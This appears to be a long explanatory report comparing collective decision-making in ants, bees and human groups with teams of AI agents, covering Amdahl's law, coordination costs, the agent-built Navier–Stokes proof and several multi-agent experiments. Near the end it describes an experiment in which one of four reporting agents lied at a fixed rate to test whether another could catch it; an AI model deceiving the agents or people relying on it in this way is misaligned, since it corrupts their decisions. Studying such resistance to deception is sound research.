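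In a 2018 experiment, Sasaki and colleagues timed how long lone ants and colonies took to choose a nest. They offered a nest with a small entrance (which the ants prefer), a nest with a large entrance, or both. Lone ants took longer when offered two nests instead of one, while colonies took less time. The difference suggests that a lone ant compares the nests with each other, whereas a colony settles on whichever nest first attracts enough ants. Accuracy was about the same, with lone ants picking the worse nest in about 16% of the two-nest trials and colonies in about 18%.

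Sasaki and colleagues caution that isolating workers of this species in an experiment may make the colony look better by comparison, because the workers rarely decide anything alone and have not evolved to do so.

### Ants and people in the same maze

Few problems suit both ants and people, but both can carry a large object together. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) had them move a T-shaped load through a tight maze built in different sizes. The longhorn crazy ants, each about 2.5 mm long, worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in groups of 26, according to Green Matters' *Scientists Compared Humans and Ants Maneuvering a T-Shaped Object Through a Maze*.

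To make the comparison fairer, the researchers prevented some human groups from talking or gesturing. Marco Giancotti explains in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People* that these participants wore masks and glasses and could influence one another only through the force they put on the load. Ants carrying food together communicate in a similar way.

The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that groups of ants did much better than single ants. A single person did better than any ant, but people in groups with restricted communication did worse than people working alone, and the slowest of these groups did worse than the best groups of ants. Groups of people who could talk freely performed about as well as their average member, but not as well as their best.

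The ants improved because a large group keeps pushing in the direction it is already moving, so it slides along a wall instead of turning back to the same dead end. The Weizmann Institute team calls this an emergent short-term memory, which a single ant lacks. People can already remember and plan, so they had little to gain from it. They also gave up their own carefully considered ideas in favour of what the group seemed to want, so the groups tried the most obvious route first, which was wrong in this maze.

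Ofer Feinerman, who worked on the study, told Nautilus that one person still has an easier time with the puzzle than a large group of ants. The result concerns how each species changes when it works in groups. It comes from a single puzzle designed so that the obvious moves fail. Working in a group might hurt performance less on problems where first impressions are usually right.

### Do some groups have more general intelligence?

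People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a tendency psychologists summarise with a single number called general intelligence, or g. In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues tested whether groups have something similar by giving a range of tasks to 192 groups of three to five people. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025), one common factor, which researchers now call c, accounted for about 43% of the variation in scores. The factor also predicted how well groups did on a further task, with a correlation of 0.52 for a computer game of checkers in one study and 0.28 for an architectural design task in another.

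The members' average intelligence was only weakly correlated with c (r = 0.15). Groups scored higher if their members took turns evenly in conversation and did well on a test of recognizing people's feelings from photographs of their eyes. Groups with more women also scored higher, because women did better on the eye test.

A share of 43% suggests a stronger factor than it really is. If groups do k tasks and every pair of tasks has the same correlation r, the leading factor accounts for

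(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

of the variation. With five tasks that have nothing to do with one another, this is already 20%. An average correlation of only 0.29 would raise it to 43%. A factor of this size therefore means that groups that do well on one task do moderately well on others.

Woolley's supporters have found the factor again. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (2014) used new tasks and found that the leading factor accounted for 49% of the variation in groups that met in person and 41% in groups that could only type to each other. The eye test predicted c equally well in both settings. Since the online groups couldn't see faces, the test probably measures something broader than reading expressions. Most people also score close to the maximum on the test, so it often can't distinguish between them.

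*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined the evidence on whether c predicts a group's performance on other tasks. Across 857 groups the correlation was 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40), which accounts for about 7% of the differences in performance between groups, much less than the checkers result suggested.

They also identified a more basic problem, that most of the studies did not account for the members' own intelligence. Only four did, with 366 groups between them. Groups with cleverer members will do better on most tasks, so a common factor will appear even if the way members work together makes no difference. *High-performing teams* (2024) set out to test Woolley's results against those of Bates and Gupta, who found that members' average IQ explained around 80% of the differences in group IQ. Woolley's correlation of 0.15 would make that share about 2%. Differences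 in tasks and samples may explain some of the gap. Nobody can yet say how much of c comes from the group itself rather than its members' intelligence, and the evidence doesn't justify choosing sociable members over able ones.

*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (2012) describes pairs of people who judged together what they had seen. Pairs whose members were about equally good did better than either member alone. When one member was much better than the other, the pair did worse than its better member, so discussion doesn't reliably let the most accurate person prevail.

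### How influence narrows estimates

Averaging works best when people's errors cancel out, and seeing other people's answers can interfere with this. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked people the same factual questions several times and showed some of them what others had answered. The estimates moved closer together, but the group's average became no more accurate. People also grew more confident, although they had learned nothing new about the questions.

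The earlier example of three people who guess 110, 120 and 130 kg for a 100 kg crate shows how this happens. Suppose they hear one another's guesses, and each moves halfway to the average of 120. The new guesses are 115, 120 and 125 kg. The range has halved, but the average is still 20 kg too high. Anyone who took the agreement as a sign of accuracy would be more sure of the wrong answer. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same danger in crowds that start out biased, where people shift towards the most common answers and can agree on a value far from the truth.

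Hearing other people's guesses can also make a group more accurate. Suppose four people guess that something weighs 90, 100, 110 and 500 kg, for an average of 200. If the last person hears the others and drops to 120, the average becomes 105, which is closer to the truth if the first three were nearly right. Studies have found that social influence can either improve or worsen a group's estimate, and *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence on the wisdom of the crowd* (2022) attributes part of the conflict between findings to how the first guesses are spread out. Influence is most helpful when a few people are far off and most are nearly right, and it does the most harm when the majority shares an error.

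Scout bees avoid much of this problem. A scout's dance influences which sites others visit, but each recruit inspects the site herself before deciding whether to support it. People who hear an estimate usually cannot check it directly.

### Hidden profiles

Groups ought to benefit most from talking when their members know different things. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested this with a kind of problem now called a hidden profile, in which the facts everybody knows favour the wrong answer and the facts that favour the right one are scattered among the members.

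In an example from *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, three judges choose between two job candidates. All three know Candidate A's three faults and Candidate B's three strengths. Each judge also knows two of A's six strengths and two of B's six faults that the other judges don't know.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts known to each judge | 2 strengths, 3 faults | 3 strengths, 2 faults |
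| All facts together | 6 strengths, 3 faults | 3 strengths, 6 faults |

Each judge alone prefers B, so a vote would be unanimous and wrong. Giving more weight to confident voters doesn't help either, as *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* points out with a similar example about a criminal suspect. The judges can find the right answer only by telling each other the facts behind their opinions.

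Groups of people are poor at pooling information that is divided among their members. In a hidden profile, members can identify the best option only by sharing what each of them knows. Lu and colleagues combined 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to choose the best option than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*.

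One reason is that a fact has more chances to come up when more people know it. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. In a group of three, a fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time, while a fact that all three know comes up 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time. In a group of eight, the shared fact comes up 94% of the time and the unshared one still only 30%. This fits another of Lu's findings, that larger groups talk for longer but spend a greater share of the discussion on what everyone already knows. People also repeat shared facts more often and don't discount the repetition, so a fact heard four times can seem to count for more than one heard once.

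### When groups gained, and what this means for AI agents

Groups gained most when the problem was too much for one member. An ant colony can keep track of eight nests or remember the way out of a dead end, which a lone ant can't do. Working as a group didn't help or made things worse when one ant could easily see which nest was better, or when one person could plan a route through the maze. An AI agent is more like the person than the ant because it can read descriptions of eight options and compare them. A team of agents therefore probably won't get the gains that colonies get from overcoming the limits of very simple members, but it might still gain on problems that are too large for any one agent.

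The successful groups also had ways to bring their members' evidence into the decision. Bees inspect sites before supporting them, and they wait for a quorum. The ants that settled in the bright nest and the judges who chose Candidate B had access to the deciding evidence, but they decided before sharing it.

The human failures may not carry over to AI. Most of these experiments used between two and eight people, and the largest human group in the maze had 26. People speak one at a time, forget what they hear and dislike being the only dissenter. Agents can exchange complete written notes in seconds, and an operator can require them all to list everything they know before any gives an opinion. Experiments on AI teams can test whether the agents then use the facts that were scattered among them. Scouts in a bee swarm also have the advantage of a shared interest in finding a good home, while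 agents working for different principals may not share a goal.

A quorum, the bees' best protection against a bad choice, could work less well among copies of one AI model. A quorum of 15 works for bees because each of the 15 scouts has made its own judgment. Fifteen copies could each inspect a proposal separately and still overlook the same flaw. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would be equivalent to about 2.9 independent inspectors by Kish's formula, and a swarm that moved after only three scouts approved a site would often choose badly.

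## What limits the gain from adding agents

An operator with a thousand copies of an AI agent can use them to do more tasks at once, to finish one task sooner, or to attempt a task that no single copy could manage. Extra agents help most when the tasks are separate. A thousand copies answering customer letters will answer about a thousand times as many as one copy, because none has to wait for the others or know what they are doing. If all of them work on the same reply, they will hardly finish it any sooner. If the reply requires an ability that one copy lacks, the other 999 may well lack it too.

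Searching software for security flaws is close to the easy case for adding agents, since an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 45 agents sharing a forum searched 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws at a roughly constant rate. Agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter of the computation, but Anthropic had told them to look only in each project's core code. For flaws in that code, the two methods used about the same amount of computation per flaw. The agents on the forum built tools and specialised, but most of their results seem to have come from searching more, over a wider area.

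### Amdahl's law

When many workers share one task, the steps that have to follow one another limit how much time they can save. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about processors in 1967. Let s be the serial fraction, the share of the task whose steps must come one after another however many workers there are. If one agent needs one unit of time for the whole task, n agents still need s for the serial steps. At best they divide the rest equally, which takes (1 − s)/n. So

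speedup = 1/(s + (1 − s)/n).

If a programming job would take one agent 100 hours, 5 of them on serial steps, a hundred agents could finish it in 5 + 95/100 = 5.95 hours, which is 16.8 times as fast. With 10,000 agents, the divisible part takes 34 seconds, but the whole job still takes just over five hours. That is 19.96 times as fast as one agent, and 56 minutes less than a hundred agents need. No number of agents can make the job more than 20 times as fast, because the serial steps always take 5 hours.

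| Serial fraction | 10 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 99.0 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.96 | 20 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

Amdahl's law limits the gain from adding agents, but not the gain from running them faster. If the agents run ten times as fast, the serial steps speed up along with the parallel ones, so the whole job takes a tenth of the time.

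It also assumes that the job stays the same size. Suppose the 100 agents take on a bigger project, with the same five serial hours but 95 hours of divisible work for each agent. In 100 hours they complete 5 + 95 × 100 = 9,505 hours of work, about 95 times what one agent would do in that time. Computer scientists call this Gustafson's law. A large group therefore gains much more from taking on a larger project than from trying to finish a fixed one sooner.

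### The cost of communication

Amdahl's law leaves out the effort of working together. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might need to talk, which is 45 for 10 agents, 4,950 for 100 and nearly 50 million for 10,000.

Suppose each agent on the 100-hour job has to spend one minute with every other agent. The job then takes

5 + 95/n + (n − 1)/60 hours.

The fastest team has 76 agents and finishes in 7.5 hours. A thousand agents need almost 22 hours, and ten thousand need about 172, which is longer than one agent would take alone. Frederick Brooks described the same effect among programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month*: adding people to a late software project makes it later.

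Hierarchy reduces the number of connections, but messages pass through more intermediaries. If 10,000 workers report to coordinators in groups of ten, and those coordinators report upwards in groups of ten as well, the organisation needs 1,000 + 100 + 10 + 1 = 1,111 coordinators. Everyone except the one at the top has a single link upwards, which makes 11,110 links instead of the 50 million needed to connect every pair of workers, and nobody has to listen to more than ten subordinates. However, a message between workers in different main branches passes through seven coordinators. If each coordinator preserves a crucial detail 95% of the time, the detail arrives intact only about 70% of the time.

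The number of messages in an AI team doesn't always grow as fast as the number of pairs of agents. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded every message and file operation in 1,902 runs by teams of coding agents. When each agent held part of a specification that the team had to piece together, two agents exchanged 6.1 messages per run, four exchanged 28.5 and eight exchanged 71.3. Much of the growth came from agents contacting each other for the first time early in the run. On a different task, a chain of 16 processing steps, teams of eight and sixteen agents both sent about 47 messages, because the larger teams mostly messaged everyone at once.

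An agent that broadcasts a message writes it only once, but every other agent has to read it. If 16 agents each broadcast once, there are 16 × 15 = 240 deliveries, and each takes up some of the limited text that an agent can keep in view. Shared files can take up less, since agents read them only when they need to. Requiring eight agents to coordinate through files cut the text they generated by about 42% on the shared specification, but raised it by 10% on a chain of four steps, because those agents were already passing their work along in files.

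Agents that exchange messages may still fail to make a decision. In one test, eight agents each wrote one step of an invoice calculation. All ten runs failed because the agents never settled whether to round at every step or once at the end. They discussed it every time, but the choice involved two agents' steps and neither agent was responsible for it. In the wider study, telling one agent in its instructions that it was the coordinator didn't reliably improve success, and it didn't make that agent a centre of communication. An operator who wants a hierarchy probably has to build it into how agents receive work.

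### Teams of agents as distributed computer systems

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes predicting how teams of language models behave from what engineers have learned over decades of getting many computers to work as one. The analogy rests on four features that agents and computers share: each has only local information, works at the same time as the others, exchanges messages with them and can fail. The study appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in November 2026, after a preprint in March that gives the experiments in detail.

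Mieczkowski and colleagues predicted that teams would save more time on tasks with fewer serial steps, as Amdahl's law implies. They also expected a trade-off between centralised teams, where one party assigns the work, and decentralised teams, where agents choose their own. Centralised teams should have fewer messages and conflicts, but one slow agent can hold up everybody else. Agents in a decentralised team can take over from a slow teammate, but they have to negotiate and may interfere with each other.

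The study tested teams of one to five agents on three programming projects: writing a library of mathematical functions, analysing simulated data and drawing an image in code. Each project had 20 parts. In the most parallel version, 18 of them were independent; in the mixed version, 10 formed a chain; and in the most serial version, 16 depended on one another. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

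When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, parallel projects sped up most, mixed ones less and serial ones hardly at all, as predicted. Even on the parallel projects, the speedup was only about 2.2, significantly below Amdahl's limit. For a project that is 10% serial, that limit rises from 1.8 with two agents to 3.6 with five. GPT-5.2 and Gemini accounted for most of the shortfall.

The researchers then let the agents choose their own parts.

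| Median result | Work assigned in advance | Agents choose their own work |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The typical self-organised team was slower than a single agent. Its members edited the same file at the same time, replaced each other's finished work and started parts whose prerequisites didn't exist yet. They sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without completing anything. As predicted, they lost less time to slow teammates, but not nearly enough to make up for the conflicts.

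On the serial projects, even teams whose work was assigned in advance used 5.8 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as one agent, and they were only 1.13 times as fast. Larger self-organised teams used more tokens than smaller ones but were no faster.

These results support the analogy, but the test rather favoured centralised teams because the researchers divided the work themselves and knew in advance which parts depended on which. A coordinating agent would have to discover these dependencies and could get them wrong. Five agents are also too few to show what happens with thousands.

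### Problems too hard for one agent

For a task that one agent usually fails, the value of extra agents depends on whether any of them could succeed alone. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, set out two opposite cases. If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each agent has a 5% chance of solving a problem and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten agents and 99.4% with a hundred. This helps only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. Correlated errors lower these chances, and if the model can't find the answer at all, adding copies doesn't help.

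In the other case, each agent holds a piece of information and one of them must collect all the pieces. If each transfer succeeds with probability q, a given agent gets everything with probability

qᴺ⁻¹.

With q = 90%, the chance that a given collector gets every piece is 73% for four agents, 21% for sixteen and about 0.003% for a hundred. Letting any of the hundred serve as the collector raises the chance to 0.3% at most. A given collector would need each transfer to succeed 99.9% of the time to have a 90% chance of getting all hundred pieces. Agents can raise q by repeating messages and confirming receipt, but that takes more time and text.

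A team can also hold more material than a single agent can use well at once. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's research tool, in which a lead agent sends others to search. The tool scored 90% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own test, while using 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI expects gains this large only when a task splits into parts that need little shared context, but it believes that most economically relevant tasks split this way.

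Teams that produce better work may also cost more and take longer. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild programs from only the documentation and a working copy whose code they couldn't read. Teams scored higher than single agents but cost three to seven times as much and took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as single agents for equivalent tasks.

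The gain depended on what the extra agents did. Beyond four, adding agents to write code brought no improvement, because they scattered the code across more files that the lead agent had to combine. Adding agents to test the code didn't help either. But adding agents to explore the original program before anyone wrote code kept raising the score, since each could investigate a different part of the program's behaviour. When Samway and colleagues used a cheaper model for this exploration, a team of 17 came within 1.4 points of a team of five strong agents and cost 70% less.

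### How many researchers can research absorb?

A large population of agents might matter most in research, because agents that improve AI could lead to still more agents. Forecasts usually assume that each extra researcher adds less than the one before, but always adds something. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, raises the number of researchers to the power of 3/4. Doubling the number of researchers then multiplies the pace of discovery by 2^0.75, or about 1.68, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. A million times as many researchers would multiply it by about 32,000.

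Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks it implausible that this rule holds without limit (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). Building a second identical factory doubles output, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery. More researchers help only if they can divide a problem into different useful parts, work on them simultaneously and combine the results. Trammell gives the example of trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

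At any moment, research can use only a limited amount of effort. "Parallelization technology", Trammell's term for anything that helps people or agents divide, coordinate and recombine work, raises that limit. Examples would include an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that organises teams of agents. The effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can put to use. If a laboratory can run a million artificial researchers but has useful work for only 10,000, doubling the number it can run adds no effective effort.

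Trammell sees two limits on the gain from adding agents in AI research. Some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but don't shorten each one. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another, learn from each other's results and fit their work together. Amdahl's law assumes that the serial fraction of a task is fixed, whereas Trammell models how quickly technology can loosen such limits while the number of researchers grows.

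The standard argument for explosive growth relies on a feedback loop. Once AI does all AI research, better algorithms let the same computers run more artificial researchers, which find still better algorithms. If this loop outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas, progress keeps accelerating. Trammell's ceiling adds another condition, which leads to three cases.

| How fast the ceiling rises | What happens after research is automated |
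|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | Explosive growth, as in the standard models |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than the technological frontier | Explosive growth, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Possibly faster growth, but no indefinite acceleration |

In the middle case, much of the available effort is wasted, but a technological explosion still follows because usable effort grows faster than technology. Trammell does not claim to know which case applies. He thinks automated research will probably still produce an explosion, but that the usual evidence can't establish whether or when it will, because past growth rates come from a period when researchers were generally scarcer than ways to use them.

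Other economists have found that an explosion could come quickly. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that speed each other up, while higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to explosive growth within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Trammell's ceiling could still apply after machines had taken over every task, so a forecast of automation alone doesn't settle the disagreement.

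### Are copies easier to organise?

Many of the difficulties of running a large organisation arise because its staff are human. New employees spend months learning what their colleagues know, but a copy of an AI agent can start with everything another copy has learned. Trammell points out that copies can also share code and experiment logs directly, and that they presumably won't leave to found a competitor.

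Fast communication could also make organisations flatter. If a coordinator could direct 100 agents instead of ten, 10,000 workers would need 101 coordinators on two levels instead of 1,111 on four. A message between distant workers would pass through three coordinators instead of seven, so with the same 95% reliability at each step, it would arrive intact 86% of the time instead of 70%. With 100 agents per coordinator, four levels could direct 100 million workers. These gains depend on each coordinator making good use of reports from 100 agents, not just receiving them quickly.

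Similarity also has a drawback, because similar agents will duplicate one another's research unless something steers them apart. When Anthropic started 30 copies on a game project at the same time, 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name. In another test, Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each make something impressive, and more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program. Trammell considers this lack of variety a severe limitation today, though he expects developers will eventually make groups of AI agents more varied in their thinking than human teams.

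Trammell accepts that replacing human researchers with copies could raise the ceiling a long way in one jump, but says a large jump "is not the same as an infinite ceiling". If research could suddenly use a thousand times as many workers, a tenfold yearly increase in agents would fill the extra room in three years, and a fourfold yearly increase would fill it in five. After that, progress would again depend on how quickly people or agents could find better ways to divide the work.

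There are early signs that some newer models can coordinate better in groups. In Anthropic's main game-building test, groups of 10 to 80 agents wrote a fantasy game over 12 hours. With two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that made it into the shared code fell steeply as the groups grew. Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, got most of their changes accepted, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while its agents actually shared files. The games were poor in every case, so better coordination alone didn't produce a better product.

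Better organisation can also improve results without a better model. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 research-level mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and a system that explored alternative approaches and had a team check each promising answer solved 78%. No single design was best for every task. The same ten agents did better as one group on some tasks and as several separate teams on others, with a difference of up to 13 percentage points.

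Neither experiment measures how the limit changes as the number of agents grows into the thousands. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period. Researchers could then find the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and measure how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

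## What teams of AI agents have achieved so far

In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents working together solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. OpenAI, which ran them, did not report how a single agent would have done, so the proof alone doesn't show how much working as a team helped. In smaller experiments that compared teams with single agents, the teams did much better on some tasks and much worse on others.

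### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treated as continuous matter. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The agents proved that a singularity can form, as OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains. In their solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth external force acts on it. A vortex forms, and its centre shrinks, stretches and speeds up while the total energy stays finite.

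OpenAI began the effort on September 1, four days after it started training a new internal model. It set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium Prize Problem and a few other important problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their own group. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, so it didn't have to guess in advance which was true.

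The agents first succeeded on an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can develop a singularity even when no external force acts on it. OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the Millennium problems, moved agents to it from the others, and gave them the Euler result. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

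The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, which they put into new prompts. This let the groups develop their own ideas before learning from one another, which reduces the risk that they all follow the same early mistake. The group that found the proof had received such prompts. It ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

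The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes, an average of 270 each, or about three an hour. They wrote about 130 billion tokens in total, or 48,000 per message, so they probably did most of their work alone. Most of the nearly 50 million pairs of agents cannot have exchanged a direct message.

OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens written for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

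### How much did the team contribute?

OpenAI did not report testing how far a single agent or a small group using the same model would get on Navier–Stokes. The model was new and significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and it improved again during the run, so much of the success may come from the model. OpenAI's figures are not enough to separate its contribution from the team's.

The hundred agents that worked on the Euler problem for 50 hours put in a total of 5,000 hours, which one agent could have done in about seven months. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in up to 880,000 hours, which would take one agent a century at the same speed. But nobody knows how much of that work was necessary, since agents in such a large group may have repeated one another many times.

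The collective that solved the Navier–Stokes problem included OpenAI's staff as well as agents. The staff chose the problems, decided when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes and arranged for ideas to pass between groups.

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof also relied heavily on earlier work by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 2023 they had shown that a version of the Euler equations develops a singularity under a rough external force. Their method combines an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. Each solution needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can be rough. The prize rules don't allow a rough force, so the remaining step was to keep the combined force smooth.

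Two people with AI tools had also come close. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, used models from several companies to extend the same method. After most of a year of slow progress, they had a computer-checked proof by August 22 that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said the company's Euler proof used a completely different method.

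OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of the pair's progress. It says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it, but it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The pair's progress suggests that a much smaller team might eventually have solved Navier–Stokes, but they had only an unverified proof of a somewhat easier version when OpenAI announced its result.

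### Searching for flaws and building a game

Anthropic compared a team of agents with agents working separately in the search for software flaws described in the previous section. The team found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw in the projects' core code, but the team was also free to search outside that code, where it found roughly half of its flaws.

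Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the team missed nine of the 21 that the separate agents found, despite writing four times as much. Using both methods would probably find the most flaws. The choice of model also made a large difference. The team of 45 that found 266 flaws ran on Mythos Preview, while a similar team on Opus 4.8 found only 41.

The agents on the forum reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. A large team can succeed despite many failed attempts if it can tell which ones worked. The Navier–Stokes agents could do this too, because a proof can be checked step by step.

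It is much harder to check whether a computer game is good. In Anthropic's game-building test, teams of 10 to 80 agents produced games that ran at speeds unsuited to people, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. Anthropic tried three ways of organising the agents, which made little difference to the results. It told some teams simply to form groups and work together. It gave others a list of specialist groups to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In the rest, it made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

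Large teams of the older models also wasted much of their work. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Newer models wasted less work, but their games were poor too. Anthropic concluded that models have poor taste in games and still need a lot of human direction.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also tested teams that build software. It reports that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and that both tokens per agent and total tokens rose in larger teams. This doesn't necessarily mean that teams of eight produce the best software.

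### Hidden profiles among AI agents

Anthropic also tested whether AI agents handle hidden profiles better than people do. Groups of four agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property, then voted for one. Anthropic ran 400 trials with each model and counted how often a majority voted for the better option.

Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models chose it 17% to 36% of the time. If four agents each tossed a coin, at least three would pick the better option 31% of the time (5 of 16 possible outcomes), so most models did about as well as chance or worse. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the agents could judge the evidence but failed to pool it, even though they can write out everything they know in seconds.

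Telling agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter might help, but it could also make them easier to fool. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four others, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by spotting contradictions. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Mythos 5 also did well on the hidden profiles, so a model can learn to use unshared facts without becoming gullible.

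Even the Mythos 5 groups did worse than one agent with all the facts. On a problem like this, a group is useful only when the operator can't give one agent all the facts, because they don't fit in its working memory or because they belong to different people who won't share them all.

### Teams and single agents with equal budgets

A team usually uses more computation than a single agent, and it may do better for that reason alone. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, removed this advantage by giving the single agent as many rounds of work as the team had in total. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models were strong in 2025, but newer ones have overtaken them, so the exact figures may not hold today.

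The study included four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator divides up the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another over several rounds.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its members can also send some messages directly to each other.

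The table gives the average success rates of the best and worst teams as percentage changes from the single agent's rate. On financial analysis, for example, single agents succeeded 34.9% of the time and centralised teams 63.1%, an increase of 81%.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
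| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing faults in software | Over 45% for most models | −2% | −15% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

On a sixth set of tasks, typing commands to a computer, independent teams did 2% better than single agents and centralised teams did 19% worse. Kim and colleagues used only 20 problems for this test and for the one on software faults, so the small differences in those results are weak evidence.

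Financial analysis suited teams because it involves searching many sources. A single agent searched news and company filings one after another and didn't cover enough of them. A team could investigate several at once.

The Minecraft tasks had few steps, and each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two assignments were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team spent part of its budget on messages about them, which left less for the task.

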